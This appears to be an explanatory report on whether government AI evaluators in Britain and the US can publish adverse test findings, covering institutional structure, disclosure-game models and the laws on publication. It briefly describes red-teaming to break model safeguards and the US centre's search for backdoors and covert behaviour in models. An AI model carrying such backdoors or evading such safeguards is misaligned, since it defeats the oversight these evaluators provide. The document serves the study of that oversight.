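# Can AI safety evaluators inside government departments publish adverse findings?

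## What government AI evaluators do, and who decides what they publish

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and unsafe behaviour. Britain founded the first one in November 2023. A year later, the British evaluator's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, counted ten such bodies worldwide in *Our First Year*.

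The British and American evaluators each sit inside a parent department that funds them and appoints their heads. Both departments also work to help the AI industry grow, so each has a dual mandate to promote the industry and judge the safety of its products. Can an evaluator in that position publish an adverse finding, meaning a test result that reflects badly on a model, its developer, the government's own policy or the evaluator itself?

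The UK institute (AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Testing a model before its release

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding paper, defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. Models do not pass or fail these evaluations. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four methods. Automated question sets measure what a model knows about a subject such as microbiology. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards. Uplift studies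 compare what people can do with the model to what they can do with a search engine. In agent tests, the model is given tools and a goal and works largely on its own.

The AI Security Institute runs automated tests first. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a round takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and writing up. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two attacking the model by hand. A large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and human studies.

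In testing before release, the developer gives the evaluator access to a model that is not yet public, and the evaluator reports back before the launch, while the developer can still fix faults. A good test also requires other help that only the developer can provide. The institute asks for a version of the model without its trained refusals, because tests of the public version may not show what the model could do if someone bypassed them. It also asks to talk with the developer's engineers and to see the developer's own test results.

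Companies volunteer their models for testing. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as the AI Security Institute recounts, eleven countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. In return, developers get an outside check that makes their safety claims more credible, a list of working attacks to defend against, and weapons knowledge that only governments hold. They also have political reasons, and may volunteer partly to avoid restrictions the government might otherwise impose. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI one day after news that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI planned a limited rollout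 after talks with the government. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn access to two of its models over a directive from the Commerce Department, which is also the parent department of the US centre.

### Why both evaluators sit in economic departments

The two evaluators date from the same summit. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce with three jobs: researching safety, finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. The institute took over the safety research, and its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), kept the other two jobs. The founding paper argues that safety helps growth, since safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The American centre is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It went to Commerce because President Biden's executive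 order on AI had given that department the relevant duties, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* explains. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) cited NIST's long history as a reason for confidence.

Since then the economic mission has moved closer to the testers. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed among the US centre's own focus areas the spread of AI through the American economy and the adoption of American AI abroad. In July 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, and the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also contains an AI Taskforce, a different body from the one of 2023, whose remit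 is growth and the transformation of public services. (As late as October the AI Security Institute still had itself down as a DSIT directorate on its home page.)

### One adverse report, from test to release

Suppose the UK institute tests an American developer's new model a few weeks before launch and finds that the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks fail within two hours. The institute has described the first steps after such a finding. The later steps are less clear, because its founding paper says results will be shared "as appropriate" without specifying who decides what is appropriate. The later steps below are therefore inferred from the lines of authority, and a real report might skip some of them.

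The developer has the first say over what evaluators can publish, because they cannot test a model without its consent. The developer is not always free to give that consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had examined them. If that is right, a foreign government can prevent the institute from testing a model and so from having any findings to publish.

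If the developer agrees, the institute's researchers write and review the experiments and a draft report before the model arrives, including the headline statements they expect to make. They compare this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's design in advance. This makes it harder for anyone to change the standard once the result is known, though the protection depends on people who saw the draft.

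The institute then tells the developer the result. At best, the developer's engineers repair the safeguard before launch. This makes the model safer for the public, but it also gives the developer a reasonable argument against publication, because the report now describes a model that nobody can use. The developer may also dispute the method, ask the institute to remove trade secrets, or ask for more time.

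A security reviewer looks for details that would help someone cause harm. In an AI evaluation, these are the prompts that broke the safeguards, and perhaps the whole type of attack. Usually the reviewer can cut the details and leave the conclusion, but may decide that even the conclusion would give attackers a hint. Not many colleagues could dispute that decision, because the institute restricts each test to named groups with a need to know and uses code names for the main companies and for each pre-release exercise. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they also mean that few people inside the institute would notice if a finding were removed.

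Next, the evaluator's head has to decide whether this result belongs in the "select portion" that the institute said in 2024 it aimed to publish. The head depends on the parent department for their job and budget, and on the developer for access to the next model. They could therefore prefer to have the problem fixed quietly, even if nobody orders them to.

The department's press office can soften the report without changing any figures, by releasing it on a busy news day or by writing the summary that most journalists will read. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* described the institute's work on AI risks as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". That description isn't false, but it shifts the emphasis from risk to good government.

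A minister may have pre-release access, which is the right to see a result before the public does. The minister may also want to delay the report, for instance until the developer it concerns has announced an investment in Britain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the AI Taskforce and attends Cabinet. The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly issued his October speech on security, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

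The last of these decision-makers is the head of government's office, which published an evaluator's warning in one real case. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, and the Prime Minister's Office published it the next afternoon. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, an article about accelerating AI and the risk that its makers lose control. He added that Burnham's government had until then taken a softer line on AI than the rest of Europe. So a warning that conflicted with government policy came out within about a day, though it was released by the Prime Minister's Office rather than the institute.

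More officials would handle an American report. The centre's head answers to NIST, NIST to the commerce secretary, and the secretary to the White House.

### Six separate powers

Publication independence consists of an evaluator's powers to decide whether, when and in what words to release its findings. The imaginary report shows that an evaluator can have some of these powers without the others.

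| Power | How an evaluator can lose it | What an outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | A developer refuses access, or officials steer testing towards some companies and away from others | Very little, since a test that never happened leaves no report |
| Reaching the conclusion | Someone outside the test team changes the verdict | Nothing, unless a draft leaks |
| Deciding on release | A superior refuses approval | Silence |
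| Setting the date | Approval comes long after the launch | A gap, if the report gives the dates of testing |
| Fixing the words | Officials rewrite the summary | A summary milder than the figures beneath it |
| Naming the developer | The report pools or anonymises its results | A fault that customers cannot trace to a product |

Scientists tend to defend the power to reach their own conclusions most strongly, but it may be the power that ministers least need to attack, because an evaluator with no say over release is only a confidential adviser. The publication date matters more for AI than for many products, because a finding about a model loses much of its use once a successor replaces that model.

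In 2024 the institute published an adverse finding without saying whose model it had tested. It reported that users had broken a language model's safeguards "immediately" with basic prompts. On its 2026 home page, it named two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in a comparison of cyber capabilities. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. An evaluator can test such a model without the developer's help, and naming it does not put future access at risk.

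### Withholding and suppression

Some secrecy is justified. Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and no serious critic would want it to publish a working method for a cyberattack. Trade secrets also deserve protection, because a developer that shows officials an unreleased model must be able to trust that rivals will not read about its design. Unfinished work can mislead, since a first round of automated tests may overstate or understate what a model can do, and the institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. It also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test.

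Suppression means withholding a finding because of whom it would embarrass. It can be distinguished from withholding for security reasons by asking whether the same people would have withheld the same material if the result had been flattering. Outsiders can almost never answer that, because they would need to see the material to judge the reason for withholding it, and a page removed for security looks the same as one removed to avoid embarrassment. Motives can also be mixed. If a report contains one dangerous paragraph and one embarrassing one, officials can cite the first as the reason for withholding both.

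Outsiders often do not know which evaluations have gone unpublished. Ilott and Leung said that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. Someone who counted the published results could work out roughly how many evaluations had stayed private, but not which ones or why. A public register of evaluations begun or completed, including those with unpublished results, would show which ones had stayed private but not the reasons.

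How much an evaluator withholds is a partial clue to whether security is the real reason. The 2024 finding about broken safeguards reported the result without the method, so evaluators can publish a finding while withholding the hazardous detail. If they withhold the finding too, the security explanation is less convincing, though it may still be correct, particularly in the weeks before a developer repairs the fault. A delay for repairs ends when the fault is fixed, whereas a report can be described as "not finished yet" indefinitely.

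### Independence on paper and in practice

In 2024 the institute called itself "an independent evaluator" in a document that also described it as part of DSIT. Both descriptions can be true, because independence from companies is different from independence from ministers. The founding paper refers to evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which concerns companies. Ilott and Leung described independence from ministers as still to come, writing that a planned law would be a critical step towards giving the institute "the power and independence required" for its work.

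Evaluators may have more or less freedom to publish in practice than their formal rules suggest. Scientists with a public reputation can resign in public protest, and a prime minister may want to hear bad news early, but budgets and appointments influence people whatever a charter promises. Jade Leung's roles at the AI Security Institute show how closeness to government can both help and hinder. Until the end of September 2026, she was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would then become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Someone in such a position can take a bad result straight to the prime minister, which staff at many independent agencies would like to be able to do, but also helps shape the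 policy that the result might reflect badly on. Freedom to publish that rests on custom can also end suddenly, as it did in 2026 when the US government ordered its centre to stop publishing.

### The kinds of evidence

Outsiders cannot inspect unpublished findings, so the evidence on publication independence has to come from several kinds of sources. Theory offers reasons to expect withholding and a way to interpret silence, but no estimate of how often withholding happens. Founding documents, laws and company agreements establish who has the formal authority to decide what is published. The publication record shows what was released and about whom, but not what was withheld. The 2026 US order is a rare visible decision to withhold, though it is only one case from one government. Food safety agencies and statistics offices fought over the same powers decades earlier, so people can study what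 happened after the rules changed, but it is unclear how well the comparison applies to a technology whose makers can refuse the test. Surveys of government scientists come closest to a view from inside, although people with a grievance may be readier to answer.

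## Why a ministry might hold back bad results, and what silence tells outsiders

Since about 1980, economists have modelled how people with private evidence decide what to reveal. The models usually describe sellers or company managers, but they apply to anyone who can withhold evidence, cannot fake it, and wants outsiders to think well of something. A ministry that houses an AI evaluator is often in that position, because it wants people to trust the AI models its growth policy depends on.

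### Why silence should give bad news away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows facts about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can conceal facts but cannot misreport them, for example because a demonstration would expose the lie. Milgrom proved that this salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

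Suppose an evaluator grades models from 1 to 10, with each grade equally common, and the ministry publishes only grades of 6 or more. Outsiders who understand this will treat silence as the average of the hidden grades, which is 3. A ministry holding a 4 or a 5 would then look better if it published. Once it publishes those grades too, silence means a grade from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so it has reason to publish the 3s as well. The same reasoning then leads it to publish the 2s, a process economists call unravelling, and after that everyone knows that silence means a 1.

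If everyone took a buried report to be dreadful, ministers would gain little by burying one, and publication independence would hardly matter. But Milgrom's proof that buyers expect the worst when a seller withholds information assumes that they can check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom acknowledged that this assumption was extreme and did not explore the alternative.

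Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why real managers are reluctant to release even forecasts that would not harm their firms' future earnings. As Jiang (2019) explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, a manager in Dye's model may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can therefore pretend to have no news, and the unravelling stops partway.

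A ministry can do the same if outsiders don't know which models its evaluator has tested. Suppose they believe that the evaluator tested half of all models. Silence may then mean that a model wasn't tested, and untested models have an average grade of 5.5. After allowing for the bad grades the ministry is hiding, outsiders treat silence as a grade of about 4.6. The ministry therefore does best by publishing grades of 5 and above and hiding 1 to 4. So a few mildly critical reports don't prove that an evaluator is free to publish severe ones.

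### A worked example

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, tests always find it, and the ministry releases only good results. Before hearing any results, outsiders put the chance of a serious flaw in any one model at 30%.

If outsiders think the evaluator tested 10% of the 1,000 models, they expect 100 tests, with 70 good results and 30 bad ones. The ministry publishes the 70 good results and says nothing about the other 930 models. Those 930 include all 300 flawed models, so the chance that any one of them is flawed is 300/930, or 32%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

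| What outsiders believe | Good results published | Models with no result | Flawed models among them | Chance of a flaw, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tested 10% of models | 70 | 930 | 300 | 32% |
| The evaluator tested 80% of models | 560 | 440 | 300 | 68% |
| The evaluator tested every model | 700 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| The evaluator tested every model, and the ministry withholds half of good results for security | 350 | 650 | 300 | 46% |

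If f is the share of models that are flawed, t the share that outsiders think the evaluator tested, and s the share of good results withheld for security, the chance that a model is flawed when the evaluator publishes nothing about it is f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − t(1 − s))).

The ministry withholds every bad result in all four rows. The first three differ only in how much outsiders know about the testing. At 10%, silence moves their estimate by two points, which nobody would notice. A rule that hides which tests took place therefore protects a ministry from embarrassment better than a rule that hides only the details. Whatever their value against leaks, the UK institute's code names for its pre-release exercises keep outsiders near the top of the table, where they know little about which tests took place.

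A public register of tests would move them to the third row if it named the models, even without releasing any results. It should also lead the ministry to publish more results. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms disclose worse news when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has any. In the grading example, if outsiders think the evaluator tested 90% of models instead of half, the ministry hides only grades 1 and 2. But if the register had only one entry per model, an evaluator could still run several rounds of tests and publish only the most favorable. Jiang describes a similar case, in which a hedge fund manager drops the fund's bad early months from its trading record because investors don't know when trading began.

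### How security reviews blur the signal

In the fourth row, everyone knows that the test happened, but silence is weak evidence of a flaw because a security review may have held back the results for legitimate reasons. This is true even if nobody abuses the review. The review also gives a ministry with something to hide a reason to define security broadly.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this case. Disclosing a result of quality x has a cost c, which the sender knows and outsiders can only guess. The sender discloses when x − c is at least P, the value outsiders place on silence. P equals the average quality of the cases in which the sender stays silent. If c is always either zero or infinite, this is Dye's model. If c is a fixed sum, it is an older model in which the sender discloses only news good enough to cover the cost. A security risk fits neither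 special case, because it varies from report to report and officials understand it better than the public does.

When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that many of the forecasts were negative surprises. So parties with an interest in good news do sometimes release bad news, partly because outsiders might otherwise assume something worse. Bertomeu and colleagues also found that when disclosure costs are generally low, more uncertainty about those costs makes disclosure less likely. If that carries over to governments, an evaluator with clear published criteria for withholding results on security grounds should release more than one whose criteria are vague.

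Publishing adverse findings carries a real security risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) recounts that disclosing a software flaw helps attackers exploit it, while the update protects only the users who install it. The paper adds that AI is making flaws so easy to find that attackers will discover them with or without disclosure. Defenders then have a head start only while they hold a newer model than the attackers do. That supports a delay before publication, but it weakens the case for permanent secrecy.

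Outsiders also have to interpret what the ministry does publish. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, a salesman may report just the most favourable ones. A ministry could do the same by publishing a full report alongside a press summary that covers only the most favourable findings.

### Why a government might bind itself to publish

Withholding bad results doesn't improve the average reputation of models if outsiders reason as they do in the table. In the second row, they are sure that 560 models are sound and put the chance of a flaw in each of the other 440 at 68%, which averages out at 30% across all 1,000. Withholding only shifts suspicion from the 240 models that the evaluator found to be flawed to the 200 that it never tested, of which 140 are sound.

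Before any results arrive, a government therefore has little to gain from the freedom to withhold them. Once the minister has a bad result, however, hiding it keeps the public's estimate at 68%, while publishing it would raise the estimate to 100%. A promise to publish everything isn't believable while the minister can still break it, so the government may do better to give the decision to someone else in advance.

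Governments have limited their own control over interest rates. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, describe how independent central banks shield monetary policy from politicians willing to risk inflation. The usual safeguards are fixed terms, protection from dismissal and separate funding. Binding rules can also outlast the government that made them, which may appeal to ministers who expect their opponents to win the next election.

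The argument weakens if the audience has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives the examples of a consumer choosing between a few products and a policymaker choosing between policies. Suppose customers buy any model with less than a 50% chance of a flaw. If the ministry tests every model and publishes everything, they buy the 700 sound ones. If it publishes nothing, the chance of a flaw is 30%, so they buy all 1,000. They also buy all 1,000 in the case shown in the fourth row of the table, where security withholding keeps the chance of a flaw at 46%. A government that cares mainly about adoption might therefore prefer to commit to secrecy or keep a generous security exemption.

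A ministry may prefer that an AI model look bad if its developer is from a rival country. The same disclosure models then imply that the ministry will publish bad results and withhold good ones.

### What conflicting goals do to an agency

Adverse findings can also go unpublished without anyone deciding to hide them. In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) combined two results from the economics of delegation. People put more effort into tasks that make their other tasks easier, and less into tasks that make them harder. They also put more effort into work that their superiors can measure. An agency will therefore neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easy to measure. Biber argues that this happens even if the agency shares the legislature's aims and no industry has captured it.

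A department can count investments and new data centres, but not the accidents that a warning prevented. The UK institute's founding paper argued that safety would help adoption, so in Biber's terms the two goals would support each other. That is plausible when a developer quietly repairs a fault before launch, but much less so when an evaluator has to criticise a company that the department is courting. Even then, Biber's theory predicts neglect more than censorship, with too few testers or a report that is repeatedly postponed for more urgent work.

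Carrigan (2012) looked for the effect in 144 US federal agencies in his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, which he later developed into a book (2017). He used the White House budget office's scores for whether 1,062 government programmes met their goals, given between 2002 and 2008. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, compared with 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did not regulate. Mixed agencies still scored about 9.5 points lower after Carrigan allowed for their budgets and for either their political leanings or their parent departments.

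The detailed results give less support to the theory that promotion crowds out safety. If it did, the regulatory programmes of mixed agencies should have scored lower than their other programmes, but the regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. Staff at mixed agencies were slightly less likely to say that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but allowing for this shrank the gap between mixed agencies and others by only 14%.

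These scores are also a rough guide to anything an AI evaluator does. As a Cato Institute review points out, the executive branch was grading its own programmes. The scores were given under a Republican president, and Carrigan found that agencies with conservative leanings scored higher. Eleven pure regulators is also a small group. The scores support a general worry about mixed missions, but they don't measure whether an agency published bad news, so they cannot show that agencies with mixed missions suppress findings.

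A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), describes a problem closer to the one AI evaluators face. It found that agencies with several missions struggle largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people, for instance by both supporting and restraining them. Japan's nuclear regulator had this conflict because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, critics blamed this arrangement and the government moved nuclear oversight to the Environment Ministry. Carrigan cautions that such reforms only show what politicians believed the cause was, and the politicians may have been wrong.

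### What closeness can buy

Separation has costs too, as the history of American offshore oil shows. Until 1982, one agency handled the work before an oil lease was issued and another managed the lease afterwards. They fought over jurisdiction, duplicated some tasks and neglected others, so the government combined the work in the Minerals Management Service. After the Gulf oil spill of 2010 it split that agency into three, but the interior secretary insisted that the three stay in close contact. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) argues formally that one agency with competing missions can outperform two if the underlying tasks need coordination.

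Closeness can also give an agency useful information. When Congress debated the Federal Reserve's powers in 2010, defenders of its role in supervising banks argued that direct contact with banks gave it data that helped it make better decisions on interest rates. Carrigan and Poole list easier information-sharing as a benefit of combining missions in one agency. They add that independence can make an agency less accountable and less transparent, and may leave it more vulnerable to capture by the industry it oversees.

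An AI evaluator has more to gain than most agencies from being close to a government department, because developers can refuse to be tested. A department can offer a developer contracts or a sympathetic hearing on policy, and can hint at regulation if the developer refuses, whereas an outside body can only ask. The department also has secret intelligence, quick access to ministers and a budget large enough to pay for scarce experts.

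Suppose, in the worked example, that an outside body gets access to 100 of the 1,000 models and publishes all 30 flaws it finds. An evaluator inside government tests 800 models and publishes no bad results, but privately tells developers about 240 flaws. If those warnings lead developers to repair one flaw in eight, the inside evaluator has prevented as much harm as the outside body would if all 30 of its published flaws were repaired.

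Whether withholding results is better than publishing them depends on whether developers act on private warnings. They may do so because the ministry could publish the results. If a developer knows the ministry never will, it has less reason to pay for a repair, which can be expensive. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether an evaluator has influence in private, because the public record is the same whether the minister was persuaded or ignored the evaluator.

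### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What should be visible if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic silence | Mild criticism comes out but severe criticism of favoured developers does not; more comes out once people know a test took place | Severe findings about named domestic developers, from tests that nobody outside knew about |
| Conflicting goals | Few tests, thin staffing and late reports, with improvement after a separation | Finished adverse reports that superiors refuse to release |
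| Binding in advance | Governments give up control of release after distrust has made their good news worthless, and trust then recovers | Rules that leave publication and trust unchanged |
| Closeness | Evaluators inside government get earlier access and more repairs than outside bodies do | Developers that refuse insiders as often as outsiders, or ignore their warnings |

Outsiders cannot always tell from the public record which of these theories is correct. If an evaluator's website has no report, a minister may have suppressed it, or nobody may have had time to write one. Staff would know which, as would anyone who could read the drafts.

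## What founding documents, laws and company agreements say about publication

No British statute gives the UK institute the right to publish a finding that ministers want to withhold. American rules offer more protection on paper, because a Commerce Department order forbids officials from blocking research over its policy implications. But the department can rewrite that order, and a model test may not count as research under it. European Union law gives its evaluator the strongest right of the three to examine a model, but no general duty to publish what it finds.

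### Britain's promise to share findings

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented the institute's founding paper to Parliament as a command paper, a formal statement of government policy without the force of law. The paper refers to "publicly accountable evaluations" and promises that the institute will make its work "available to the world". A weaker clause says the institute will share findings as appropriate with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. That clause sets no deadline and does not require that everyone get the same version, so the institute could give ministers a full report and the public two paragraphs without breaching it.

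According to the same paper, the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. This makes publication more important, because the institute can tell people about a fault but cannot order a repair as a regulator could. Publication may also be easier, since a company has less to challenge in court when a finding has no legal consequences.

Ministers have since described the institute's work with less emphasis on informing the public. When they renamed it in February 2025, their statement, published by the UK Parliament, focused on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. It also listed partners including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community. More work with such partners probably means more classified material and more reasons to withhold results.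 By November 2026, the AI Security Institute's stated mission on the government's website was to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It could carry out that mission by reporting its findings to ministers without publishing them.

The present government has no particular obligation to follow the founding paper either. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government issued it, and Britain has changed prime minister twice since then.

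### The reorganisation of July 2026

When Burnham became prime minister, he split DSIT's work among three departments, as the Cabinet Office set out on 22 July. The business department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, took on science and support for innovative firms. The culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service. The Cabinet Office took on the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector.

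The move put some distance between the institute and the officials who help technology firms grow, but it did not end the dual mandate and may even have added a conflict. The institute's parent department, the Cabinet Office, now leads on getting civil servants to use AI, so a report that a widely used model has weak safeguards could embarrass it as a customer. DSIT had the same problem because it also promoted AI in public services, but the problem is larger at the Cabinet Office, whose choices affect every other department.

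According to the Cabinet Office, the new AI Taskforce reports to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, and to Narayan, the AI minister. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office put the institute in the same office as the Taskforce, but on paper the two are separate. It did not name the official or minister to whom the institute's director would report.

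Narayan leads the Taskforce, and he also announced in October that the institute had begun testing the latest models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, addressed him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. A minister with those jobs has reasons to want frank testing but also to avoid bad publicity.

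Several senior officials have also worked on both evaluating AI and promoting it. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists AI opportunities and the institute as the post's two responsibilities. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that a year later he was appointed to lead the taskforce, which promotes AI.

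The institute's current director, Henry de Zoete, took over in August 2026 from Adam Beaumont, who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. De Zoete had played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He had joined DSIT in March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026).

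Jade Leung's case is the clearest because she held both kinds of job at once. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, her work as adviser included economic growth, on which she also reported to the science secretary. When she stepped back, Narayan thanked her in the Cabinet Office announcement for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up the building of data centres.

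None of these careers proves that anyone has softened a report, and someone who has run the tests may defend them better in a meeting about growth than a stranger could. But conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover private interests, so they would do little about an official who put growth first. In her letter, for example, Onwurah objected to a plan by Matt Clifford, chair of the public research funder ARIA, to keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, and asked whether his stepping out of some decisions could be enough. Her questions would not apply to an official whose second job was also in government.

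### What British law protects

The institute has no statute of its own and no legal identity separate from the Cabinet Office. British officials generally act in their minister's name, so a minister can overrule the institute's director on publication without changing any law.

Civil servants have more protection for their conclusions. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to publish a code of conduct for them. The Civil Service Code obliges them to set out facts truthfully and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers, so a tester can cite it when refusing to change a failed result to a pass. The code also forbids them to disclose official information without authority, which includes posting a failed result online.

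Independent scientific advisers have more freedom. Under the government's Principles of Scientific Advice, they may publish their research and speak publicly about their advice even when it conflicts with policy, subject to confidentiality. The principles do not cover civil servants, which excludes almost everyone at the AI Security Institute. Members of the institute's advisory board, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in a June 2026 listing, might have a better claim to this freedom, but they could only speak about results they had been shown.

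Outsiders can request a report under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials can refuse on several grounds that suit a model evaluation:

- national security
- damage to a company's commercial interests
- information that a company supplied in confidence
- research that is still under way and that officials intend to publish

Most of these grounds require them to weigh the public interest in disclosure, and the information commissioner can overrule them. An appeal can take months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The applicant also has to know roughly what to ask for, which is hard when the institute uses code names for its pre-release tests.

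Whistleblowing law does more to protect employees than to make findings public. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a concealed danger to their employer or to certain official bodies and, under stricter conditions, to the press. Workers lose this protection if the disclosure is a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act. An employee could safely report a suppressed finding to a superior, but that superior could be the person who suppressed it.

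Ministers have talked about new AI laws, but not about whether government evaluators can publish adverse findings. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government committed to considering using its cyber security bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In his speech the same day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The state would learn more about AI failures from better incident reporting, but its own testers would not gain a right to tell the public what they find.

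Only legislation could give the institute a right to access the models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A law that protected publication but left access voluntary might backfire if developers responded by sharing less.

### The American centre's mission

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US centre's duties. The centre is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps to write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Because these evaluations are unclassified, their results are not automatically secret, but the listed duties do not include publishing results or warning the public.

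The centre must also represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gives it a reason not to publish adverse findings. If it published a finding that an American model readily helped people plan attacks, a foreign regulator could cite this as grounds for restricting the model, and the centre would have undermined part of its own mission. In Britain the conflict between promoting AI and testing it lies mainly in the parent department and the careers of its officials, but in the United States it is also part of the evaluator's own duties.

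The centre's mission also differs for American and foreign models. The centre is to assess the capabilities of both, but its duty to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour covers only adversaries' systems. Its national security tests could still reveal serious faults in an American model. But if the centre followed its instructions to the letter, it would look harder for some faults in Chinese models than in American ones, and its publications could make Chinese models seem worse even if nobody withheld any findings.

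The centre has no statute of its own, although members of Congress have introduced bills to give it one. Because it is part of NIST, its staff are subject to the Commerce Department's rules on what scientists may say in public.

### Commerce and NIST rules on scientific communication

The department's main rules on public communication are in Department Administrative Order 219-1, from 2008, which treats research differently from official statements. The order defines a fundamental research communication as one that presents basic or applied research of a kind scientists ordinarily publish. An employee must submit the written material in advance to the head of the agency or someone the head has chosen. That reviewer may not approve or refuse it because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. Researchers may also give the public their own scientific conclusions, as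 long as they don't present them as the department's view.

If the order covered an adverse finding, a NIST manager who refused a paper because it embarrassed the commerce secretary would break the department's own rules. No British rule on the institute's work goes as far as this order.

The order probably does not cover most model tests. Its definition of research communications excludes anything containing proprietary, classified or legally restricted information, and a test of an unreleased model usually draws on the developer's secrets. A public warning about a named product also looks more like an official statement, which public affairs officials clear and the ban on policy-based refusals does not cover. Staff could publish the test method as research and send the verdict on the model through official channels, but the order would then protect only the method. The verdict is more likely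 to cause embarrassment, and officials could still refuse to release it on policy grounds.

NIST also has its own editorial review. Technical readers and supervisors check a manuscript, and an editorial review board considers its quality and whether it follows NIST policy. Careful review is worthwhile because a mistaken adverse finding could seriously harm a company, but it also lets several people delay a report by asking for another revision, without having to refuse it.

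President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, asks agencies to be open about their methods and uncertainties and to accept negative results as useful. It also directs them to release the data, analyses and conclusions behind scientific information that they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Evidence that a popular model's safeguards fail would seem to qualify, but the agency itself judges how much effect the information will have. The order also has exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

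Under the order, each agency head chooses a senior political appointee to oversee the handling of alleged breaches. The process can lead to corrections of scientific information and to discipline for staff. Some corrections will be justified because a scientist overstated a result, but an appointee who disliked a sound result could use the same process to call it bad science. The order creates no right that a scientist or a journalist could enforce in court.

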